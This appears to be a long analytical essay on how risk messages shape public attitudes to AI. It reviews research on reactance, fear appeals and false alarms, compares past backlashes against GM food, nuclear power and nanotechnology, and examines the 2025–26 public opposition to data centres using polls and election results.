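People can also resist a message because they feel pushed. *Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces the idea to Brehm's work in 1966. Researchers usually measure reactance by asking people how angry a message made them and what objections came to mind. "You must stop using chatbots" should produce more reactance than "You may want to use chatbots less".

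*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and confirms that controlling language produces more reactance than milder language, with a correlation of 0.20. Stressing losses rather than gains made no detectable difference (−0.02), although few studies tested this. So telling people about a danger doesn't seem to provoke them the way giving them orders does.

In the same studies, angrier people were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts about the message (−0.18). If anger and negative thoughts cause the resistance, we can estimate how much controlling language costs. It raised anger by a correlation of 0.21 and negative thoughts by 0.17, so the loss of persuasion is roughly

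$$0.21 \times 0.23 + 0.17 \times 0.18 \approx 0.08,$$

which is a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between the forceful and the mild version. The real cost is probably smaller, because anger and negative thoughts overlap, and because people who disagreed from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade. The comparison is also with a milder message. A forceful message could do worse than a polite one and still do better than silence.

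The size of the effect seems to depend on the audience. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined studies of health messages, covering 10,658 participants in total. The results broadly supported the theory but varied a lot between studies, partly with participants' age and gender.

Messages about climate change can cause reactance without backfiring. Some experiments found that American conservatives felt reactance when they read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) analysed 20 experiments on such messages, with 19,200 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes 0.09 standard deviations towards accepting or worrying about climate change. The effect was 0.11 among liberals and 0.06 among conservatives, a difference that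 could be due to chance.

Rode and colleagues conclude that conservatives may resist these messages but find no sign that the messages backfire. However, they estimate that the true effect on conservatives in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.06 and 0.19, so a particular message could do slight harm.

### Fear

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte 1995) sets out the most influential account of when this works, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated.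 Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

This is a concern for warnings about human extinction, because an ordinary person can't do much about it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press that nothing could be done to control AI. The model predicts that people in his position will respond with avoidance.

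*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of fear appeals, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with less frightening messages or none. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

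| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people that they can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 92 |
| Doesn't tell them this | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

The first two rows support only the weaker half of Witte's prediction. Frightening messages worked better when they included a workable response, but they still worked on average without one. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, warns that fear appeals which don't explain how to reduce a risk "can backfire". Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals clearly backfired. The only negative average they found (−0.11) was for messages that mentioned death and asked people to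 give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning, and it was too close to zero to be convincing.

Very strong fear did not reverse the effect either. In the 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did 0.05 standard deviations worse than the moderate one (margin of error about 0.29). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that extra fear stops helping beyond some point but does no harm, though the margin is wide enough that the data are also compatible with a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

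These results are less reassuring for AI than they look. Most of the studies were about health, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by seeing a doctor. A warning about smoking can work without telling people what to do because they already know to quit, but few people know what they could do about transformative AI. The studies that mentioned a response may also have differed from the others in other ways, since mentioning one was not randomly assigned across all 248 samples.

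There is also a persistent dispute about whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who say they trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. A 2024 review of 54 articles on vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

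Climate change resembles AI in that one person can't solve it, and research on climate "doom" messages has had mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate change information on social media the most, but none of the 11 approaches increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and about half reduced it. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* found some evidence that gloomy messages make people more willing to make an effort. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* found that people who saw doom headlines as more manipulative had slightly weaker intentions to act, but this may be because people who don't want to act are quicker to call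 a headline manipulative.

### False alarms and hype

A warning can persuade people today but make them less willing to listen to the next one. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, when about three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

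Such places may differ in other ways, but experiments have found similar, smaller effects. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) gave people advice about overnight frost and had them decide whether to salt roads. Participants followed the advice somewhat less when it had often been wrong. Giving them the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

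Warnings about AI are harder to check. If someone says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years and nothing happens, the warning may still have been right. But the public may think it was wrong, especially if it came without a number. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", which made many computers unable to handle the year 2000. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

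Exaggerated promises could damage trust in a similar way, although researchers have discussed this far more than they have measured it. Paul Slovic (1993) asked students how imaginary news items about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying about an accident, reduced trust more than good news increased it. If real trust works like this, a company that makes one false promise may need to keep several others to regain the trust it lost. Later studies found that the imbalance is weaker among people who already favour a technology, because they discount bad news about it.

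Being open about limitations seems to do little harm and may help. Jakob Jensen (2008) gave readers news reports about cancer research. Readers trusted the scientists more when the reports included the limitations of the research and attributed them to the scientists who did it.

### How a danger grows or shrinks as people pass it on

Experiments usually test one message on one person at a time. Outside them, people hear about a danger from journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each choose what to repeat and what to add. Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) called this process the *social amplification of risk*. People and organisations strengthen or weaken the signal of danger from an event as they pass it on. The public then responds, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new laws. The effects of these responses can spread to other companies or technologies and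 become news in turn.

A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows how far the effects can spread. Scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the radioactive material inside killed four people and contaminated about 250. More than 100,000 others queued for radiation checks. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, and buyers shunned the region's farm produce, although it was clean.

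The same process can make a danger seem smaller than it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Radon gets little attention, perhaps because there is nobody to blame and no single dramatic event to report.

"Amplification" implies that the public's view of a danger can be compared with its true size. That comparison works for radon but not for transformative AI, because AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction and there are no past cases to settle who is right. So nobody can say with confidence whether the public overestimates or underestimates the danger. The framework is also better at describing a scare afterwards than at predicting which event will cause one.

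### Genetically modified food

Many Europeans first heard about genetically modified (GM) food during the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), which vets in Britain identified in 1986. The British government banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in 1989, but slaughterhouses often failed to follow the rules properly. Ministers told the public that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

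A public inquiry reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. But the inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

GM food arrived at almost the same time. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and at first it sold well. That autumn, American suppliers began shipping GM and ordinary soya mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained GM soya. Officials and companies said that GM food was safe, and researchers have found no confirmed case of it making anyone ill. But shoppers bore whatever risk there was, while American farmers and their seed suppliers got most of the gains. Few GM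 products besides the tomato purée offered shoppers any benefit.

Opposition to GM food grew quickly from 1998, when the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and the Royal Society later called Pusztai's work flawed. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

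In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?", with more than 600 local meetings. About 37,000 people returned feedback forms, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, and a separate representative survey found more moderate views. Just over a third opposed GM food, and a similar number neither supported nor opposed it.

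The organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met twice, two weeks apart, and researched the subject in between. As they learned more, they accepted some possible benefits, particularly for medicine and poor countries, but their doubts grew stronger. This is some evidence against the deficit model, although the group was small and there was no comparison group.

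The government's next decision was more favourable to GM crops than most of the feedback had been. In March 2004 it approved one type of GM maize, with conditions, and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape. Field trials had found that the GM maize did less harm to wildlife than conventional maize, while the GM beet and oilseed rape did more harm than their conventional equivalents. The maize company withdrew its product within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

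The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that BSE caused the rejection of GM food. The tomato purée kept selling for more than two years after the BSE announcement. In Austria, 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM food in 1997, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. Claire Marris and colleagues (2001) ran 55 focus groups in five European countries and concluded that people saw BSE as one example of how institutions normally behave, along with other occasions when officials had denied uncertainty or failed to enforce their own rules.

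### Nuclear power

Reassurance about nuclear power went wrong most clearly in Japan. For decades, power companies and officials told the public that a serious accident could not happen, a belief that Japanese critics call the "safety myth". In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that it had falsified safety records. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

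TEPCO's promise that there was no danger made it hard for the company to prepare for an accident. A parliamentary investigation found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had put off stronger safety measures partly because it feared they would make local people think the plant was unsafe.

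The people who lived around Fukushima Daiichi bore the risk, but the plant supplied electricity to the Tokyo area, and they got theirs from another company. The host towns did receive jobs and large subsidies, though the subsidies were poor compensation for losing a town.

By the summer of 2011, about seven in ten Japanese wanted to phase out nuclear power. Better communication alone would hardly have prevented this, since the danger people now feared was real. Opinion later partly reversed. In February 2023, after energy prices had risen sharply, 51% of respondents to an *Asahi Shimbun* poll favoured restarting reactors and 42% were against.

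False reassurance about a technology does not always lead the public to reject it. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the French agriculture ministry falsely announced that France had completely escaped the fallout. Many French people still resent this, but France went on getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. It had no major accident of its own and few other domestic sources of energy.

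### Nanotechnology

In the early 2000s, many scientists expected the public to fear nanotechnology as it had feared GM food. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) described swarms of tiny killer robots, and the ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium. The sociologist Arie Rip called the scientists' anxiety "nanophobia-phobia", meaning fear of the public's fear.

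The backlash did not happen. Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk than benefit by three to one. Over 40% were unsure.

Institutions did behave differently with nanotechnology. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report that described what scientists did not know about the safety of nanoparticles and recommended that factories treat them as hazardous. Governments paid for public discussions and safety research, and since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials. Workers and consumers faced most of the possible risk, but consumers also benefited, for example from sunscreens that don't leave a white film.

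These efforts probably deserve little credit for preventing a backlash. Only 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology in 2004, and the public discussions reached very few people. Most people had no opinion to change. "Nanotechnology" also covers hundreds of unrelated products, so a problem with one did not obviously threaten the rest.

In 2006 about 100 people in Germany had breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the manufacturer recalled it. Investigators soon found that it contained no nanoparticles. The scare faded, but the product's name alone could easily have given campaigners a symbol.

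### What caused the backlashes?

The lessons people often draw from these cases, such as "never offer false reassurance" or "make sure the public benefits", become less certain when we compare the cases with similar ones in other countries.

| Case | Earlier false reassurance | Harm from the technology | Who gained at first | Lasting rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Britain | About beef | None confirmed | Farmers abroad, seed companies | Yes |
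| GM food, United States | No scandal like BSE | None confirmed | Farmers, seed companies | No |
| Nuclear power, Japan | Yes | Meltdowns and mass evacuation | TEPCO and its customers | For about a decade |
| Nuclear power, France | About Chernobyl | No major accident | Electricity users | No |
| Nanotechnology | None comparable | None widely known | Manufacturers, consumers | No |

Lack of benefit to shoppers can't fully explain the rejection of GM food, because American shoppers gained as little as British ones and mostly accepted it. False reassurance isn't enough by itself to cause lasting rejection either, as the French case shows. In this table, lasting rejection occurred only where a reassurance had failed and people in the country had suffered serious harm. But five cases can fit many patterns by chance, and Austria's opposition to GM food doesn't fit this one.

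The larger problem is that people choose cases that are famous because they went badly, such as GM food and Fukushima. Anyone who looks for communication mistakes before a disaster will find some, since every large organisation makes them. To know whether the mistakes matter, we would also need to count the technologies that people accepted despite similar mistakes. Mobile phones, for example, spread to almost everyone during years of alarming stories about brain tumours.

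The cases are better evidence of how a backlash can happen than of how likely one is. TEPCO's admission shows that reassurance can delay safety measures, and the BSE inquiry gives good reason to think that broken assurances reduced trust in the British government. Neither can be used to estimate how likely a misleading statement about AI is to turn the public against it. A fairer test would start with a list of new technologies, record what companies and governments said and did about each one, and only then wait to see which the public rejected.

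## Is the present hostility to AI a failure of communication?

Poor communication explains only part of the hostility to AI. It is a weak explanation for the most visible part, opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on. During 2026 Americans turned sharply against data centres, while their general opinion of AI barely changed. Most opponents gave practical reasons, such as water and energy use. Executives' warnings probably had more effect on expectations about jobs, since far more people expect AI to destroy jobs than have lost one to it.

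### The backlash of 2025–26

Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that few Americans had heard of data centres two years earlier. Five technology companies then planned to spend more than $700 billion on them in the United States in 2026 alone, and developers looking for large plots moved deep into the countryside. There, conservative farmers and ranchers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing the data centres over water, pollution and lost farmland. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building.

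An early political sign came in 2025, when data centres' effect on electricity bills became an issue in special elections for Georgia's utility regulator, and Democrats took two of its five seats from Republicans (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, moved to block new large data centres for up to a year. This was the country's first statewide moratorium, though politicians had proposed one in at least a dozen states (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine had come close, but its governor vetoed the measure because it would have stopped a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

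In September protesters gathered outside an industry conference in Austin, Texas. On midterm election day, 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Arria, 2026, *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*). CNBC counted ten states with such measures (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*), while Ruddock counted thirteen. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

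These votes are good evidence of how people act, because each was only about data centres. But opponents have little reason to force a vote where they expect to lose, so their 40 wins out of 41 don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

Candidate races are harder to interpret. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, though most voters did not rank the subject among their top issues. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley backed a moratorium only after his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line.

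AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most Republicans with AI super PAC money lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, so these candidates may have lost because of their party. The industries deny that they lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), although the races they won were mostly for safe seats.

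Hostility has also appeared at universities and at work. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a March 2026 editorial in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, which argued that AI "cannot coexist with education". It also describes a survey in which 44% of Generation Z workers said they were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy in at least one way. "Sabotage" ranged from putting company secrets into chatbots to refusing to use AI at all, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

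### Data centres and AI in general

Polls on local data centres give very different results.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose a data centre in their area | Support it |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, published by February | 28% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | about 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% |

Some of the variation comes from how many respondents gave a neutral answer. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side, whereas a quarter of those in Annenberg's summer survey neither supported nor opposed a data centre. The *Politico* result is harder to reconcile with the others, and differences in wording or sampling probably contributed.

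Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* compares opposition to data centres and nuclear power plants, using similarly worded questions. In March 2026, 71% opposed a data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) is the most useful comparison because it tracks opinion of both data centres and AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in about four months. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

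People can evidently turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI. A good explanation of the backlash therefore has to account for both the rapid shift in opinion on data centres and the slower shift on AI in general. Negative answers about AI in Gallup and Quinnipiac polls rose by roughly 10 points in a year.

### Executives' warnings and promises

Many commentators blame the hostility to AI on what AI companies say. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) argues that the industry had an attractive story about freeing people from drudgery, but alternated between fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts. Lawmakers in Washington now see AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

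The best-known warning about jobs came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If such warnings caused the hostility, opinion should get worse after them. The rise in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures over the following year fits this, but the answers to Pew's question about concern changed by only 2 points. Concern jumped more in 2023, when executives were signing a statement about extinction and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the two.

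If coverage of these warnings is turning people against AI, those who have heard more about AI should be more negative about it. But Annenberg found that, after accounting for how much people used AI, how much they had heard about it did not predict their view of its effect on the country. This is a rough test, since someone can hear a lot about AI without hearing much from executives.

News coverage became more fearful in 2026. The media analysis company CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles and found that fear overtook excitement for the first time in the third quarter, by 38% to 32% (Doglu, 2026, *AI Reputation in Media*). Journalists may have been influencing the public or reporting on a public that was already hostile, but opposition to data centres had risen sharply before most of that quarter's articles appeared.

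Experiments also give little reason to think that a single warning changes policy views much or for long. However, executives who know the technology from the inside have repeated their warnings for years, and no experiment has reproduced those conditions.

Warnings better explain what people expect to happen to jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and only 5% expected more. Yet in the poll of young adults that Talev describes, just 3% had lost a job to AI and 61% didn't know anyone who had. Most people must have based their expectations on something other than their own experience, and executives' warnings are an obvious source, along with news of layoffs.

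Public hostility to AI may not be a failure of communication. If an executive sincerely expects AI to replace many workers and says so, people who dislike the prediction have understood it. Better wording could make it sound kinder, but they would still have reason to object.

*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that companies shouldn't voice fears about their own products, because airlines learned that talking about safety made passengers think about crashes. But airlines have decades of evidence that flying is safe, so they hide little by keeping quiet. AI companies have no such record, and they could lose more trust later by staying silent about dangers they believe in, as Japan's nuclear industry did through false reassurance.

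### Costs, jobs and imposed use

Annenberg found that frequent users of AI were the least hostile to it, which suggests that bad experiences with AI tools are not the main cause of hostility. Of people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The difference remained after Annenberg controlled for party, age, education, income and other characteristics. However, people who have bad experiences may stop using AI, which would leave mostly satisfied users.

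Compulsory use could be an exception. Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns, told The Verge that nobody in her immediate peer group used AI except friends in computer science, who were "essentially mandated to use it". Surveys that measure only how often people use AI can't distinguish these reluctant users from enthusiasts. Other complaints about everyday AI, such as poor AI-generated content on social media, are also plausible causes of hostility, as are safety incidents, but their effects are hard to separate from those of everything else in the news.

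The evidence on costs is much stronger. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes how the *Politico* poll varied the amount a local data centre would add to the respondent's monthly energy bill. Support was 37% when the question mentioned no cost, 23% when the increase was $5 and 12% when it was $50. When asked what concerned them most, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

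More than a third of supporters therefore withdrew their support at an extra $5 a month, and a smaller number withdrew it when the increase rose from $5 to $50. This suggests that many people object to paying anything for a technology company's building. Respondents may also react strongly to any cost a pollster mentions, even one they would hardly notice on a real bill. The poll shows that costs can reduce support, but not how much of the present opposition they caused.

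Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources the centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were general worries about AI. So a campaign that made AI itself more popular would not address most of these objections.

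Concern for the environment seems to matter more than concern about energy supplies. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who weren't worried. Among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who weren't worried.

Much of this experience must be second-hand. Few people can have had a data centre built near them in the four months when opposition rose by 12 points, and Gallup found no meaningful difference between cities and rural areas. Most opponents are probably reacting to reports from other towns, or to what they expect in their own. Communication matters, but much of it comes from neighbours, campaigners and local news, which companies don't control.

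### Distrust of companies and government

People who distrust AI companies have less reason to believe their promises, and people who distrust the government can't rely on it to make companies act responsibly. In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies developing and using it responsibly.

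Distrust was widespread well before the backlash. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024 the figure for companies was also 59%, and for government it was 62%. If distrust hardly changed, it can't by itself explain why hostility grew, though it could have made people quicker to object once data centres arrived. Distrust better explains the change among young adults, because their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell sharply between 2025 and 2026, while their view of AI worsened.

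The stable averages also hide large changes within each party.

| Little or no confidence in … | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Confidence in government to regulate AI evidently depends on who is in power, since Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys.

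Distrust explains Republican opposition to data centres less well. Republicans have become more confident in government and companies, and Trump has said that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data centre because of the jobs and taxes. Yet 54% of Republicans opposed one in their area in Annenberg's summer survey, compared with 69% of Democrats. If distrust of the messenger were the only problem, praise from a president they support should have reduced their opposition more.

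People can distrust the government and still want it to do more to regulate AI. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said it had done too little, and in Pew's, 67% doubted that it could regulate AI well. At least a third of Americans therefore probably hold both views.

Comparing countries could help separate the explanations. In Pew's 2025 surveys, 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 34% of people in the median country. Executives' words alone can't explain that difference, because people everywhere can hear them. But Americans hear them more often, and the United States also has its own building boom and political divisions. A fairer test would compare countries with similar AI use and construction but different levels of trust in government.

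### Is the hostility reasonable?

*Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes executives who believe more cheerful messages would win the public over. Critics reply that people have judged the industry correctly and that it should change what it does. *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) lists some of the conduct critics object to: companies trained AI on other people's work without permission, dismissed the programmers who helped build it, and told artists and writers that machines would outperform them.

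The dispute over data centres is also about fairness. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the people closing their schools for lack of money "giving billions to data centers". Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. Someone who knows this and opposes another data centre hasn't misunderstood anything. Crowley is considering rules that address such complaints by making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project goes ahead, and protecting households from the energy costs.

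The reply is that fear and misinformation still distort people's judgment. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports a June 2026 poll in which few people claimed to know a lot about data centres. Young adults also seem to overestimate how many people around them have lost a job to AI. The industry warns that moratoriums have costs too, such as lost tax revenue. The former mill town in Maine shows that some places want a data centre.

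Pew's surveys give this reply some support. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports changes in the share of Americans who call data centres "mostly bad" for different things.

| Mostly bad for … | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| the environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
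| local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Opinion became more negative on every item at once, including jobs and taxes, where data centres have their strongest case. The affect heuristic predicts this even if people have learned nothing new about each subject. But some people may have learned about tax exemptions or about how few permanent jobs a data centre provides, so the uniform shift doesn't prove that their judgment is distorted.

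Lack of knowledge doesn't make someone's objection wrong. A person may know little about cooling systems and still be right that the local water supply is short. Familiarity with AI also seems to do little to reduce opposition. In Annenberg's survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

### What companies changed in 2026

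In July 2026, Anthropic tried to address public fears directly with an advertisement about hard questions, which Сизов (2026) describes in *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* ("Anthropic's newest ad scares people"). It showed a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition and rows of gravestones, while voices asked whether people could trust AI and who would press the brakes if necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had thought it was satire. Other critics were appalled that the company had apparently used a picture of Arlington National Cemetery. Many of these critics seemed to work in technology, so their reactions are a poor guide to public opinion.

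Other companies changed what they offered communities more than how they communicated. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* ("AI can't win people's affection"), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that technology companies were offering towns job guarantees, investment in clean water and other local benefits. In one Louisiana parish, teachers received $50,000 bonuses because of a Meta data centre. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs were also changing tactics by late October in response to opposition from both parties.

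It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. The super PACs' poor results can't be separated from the effect of a national swing to the Democrats. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found slightly less opposition than Annenberg had in the summer, but the two pollsters use different methods, so the difference doesn't show that opposition fell.

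A company could learn more by comparing towns that receive an offer with similar towns that don't. A guarantee that household bills won't rise would be a good offer to test first. In the *Politico* poll, support was 14 points higher when the question didn't mention a bill increase than when it mentioned one of $5 a month. A guarantee might raise support by less than that, because people would have to believe it.

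## What makes an explanation of a complex technology work?

An explanation of AI can help people understand it, trust it as much as it deserves, or support it. Techniques that achieve one goal often do little for the others, and some do harm. Presenting numbers differently can improve understanding a lot. The largest changes in attitudes to AI have come from events where citizens question experts for a day or more, but researchers have hardly checked whether those changes last.

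### Three different aims

Understanding is what people can show in a test, for example by predicting what a chatbot will get wrong. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable something is. Someone with calibrated trust relies on a chatbot where it is usually right and checks its answers where it often fails. Persuasion, the aim of many messages about AI, is a change in what people favour.

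Explanations can increase people's trust in an AI system without helping them judge when to trust it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with advice from an AI system. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. British ministers similarly encouraged more trust than the evidence justified when they reassured the public about beef.

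### Analogies and human-like language

People who learn about something unfamiliar through an analogy may carry over wrong conclusions along with the right ones. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner (1983) asked students who knew little physics about simple electrical circuits. Those who pictured electricity as flowing water did better on questions about batteries, while those who pictured a moving crowd did better on questions about resistors, which are easy to imagine as narrow gates in the crowd's path. The students had chosen these pictures themselves, so other differences between them may have contributed to the results.

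Calling a language model "autocomplete" conveys that it produces text by predicting what comes next, but makes it hard to see how the model could complete a day's programming. Calling it "a digital colleague" conveys that it can do such work, but hides how it produces text. Using both comparisons and saying where each one fails is probably safer than looking for a perfect one.

Comparisons seem to be better for teaching than for persuading. Louis Alfieri and colleagues (2013) combined 57 experiments and found that comparing examples improved learning by about 0.50 standard deviations on average. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard (2002) found that metaphors were only about 0.14 standard deviations more persuasive than literal language (r = 0.07).

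Critics argue that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a system "knows" or "decides", makes people trust it too much. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, announced a decision to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", partly because it might lead people to overestimate the technology.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms increases trust. The study used short pitches for eight pairs of fictional products, such as two drones or two health apps. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, with the descriptions assigned at random. Participants then chose the product they would be more likely to trust, or the one they thought would give users better results.

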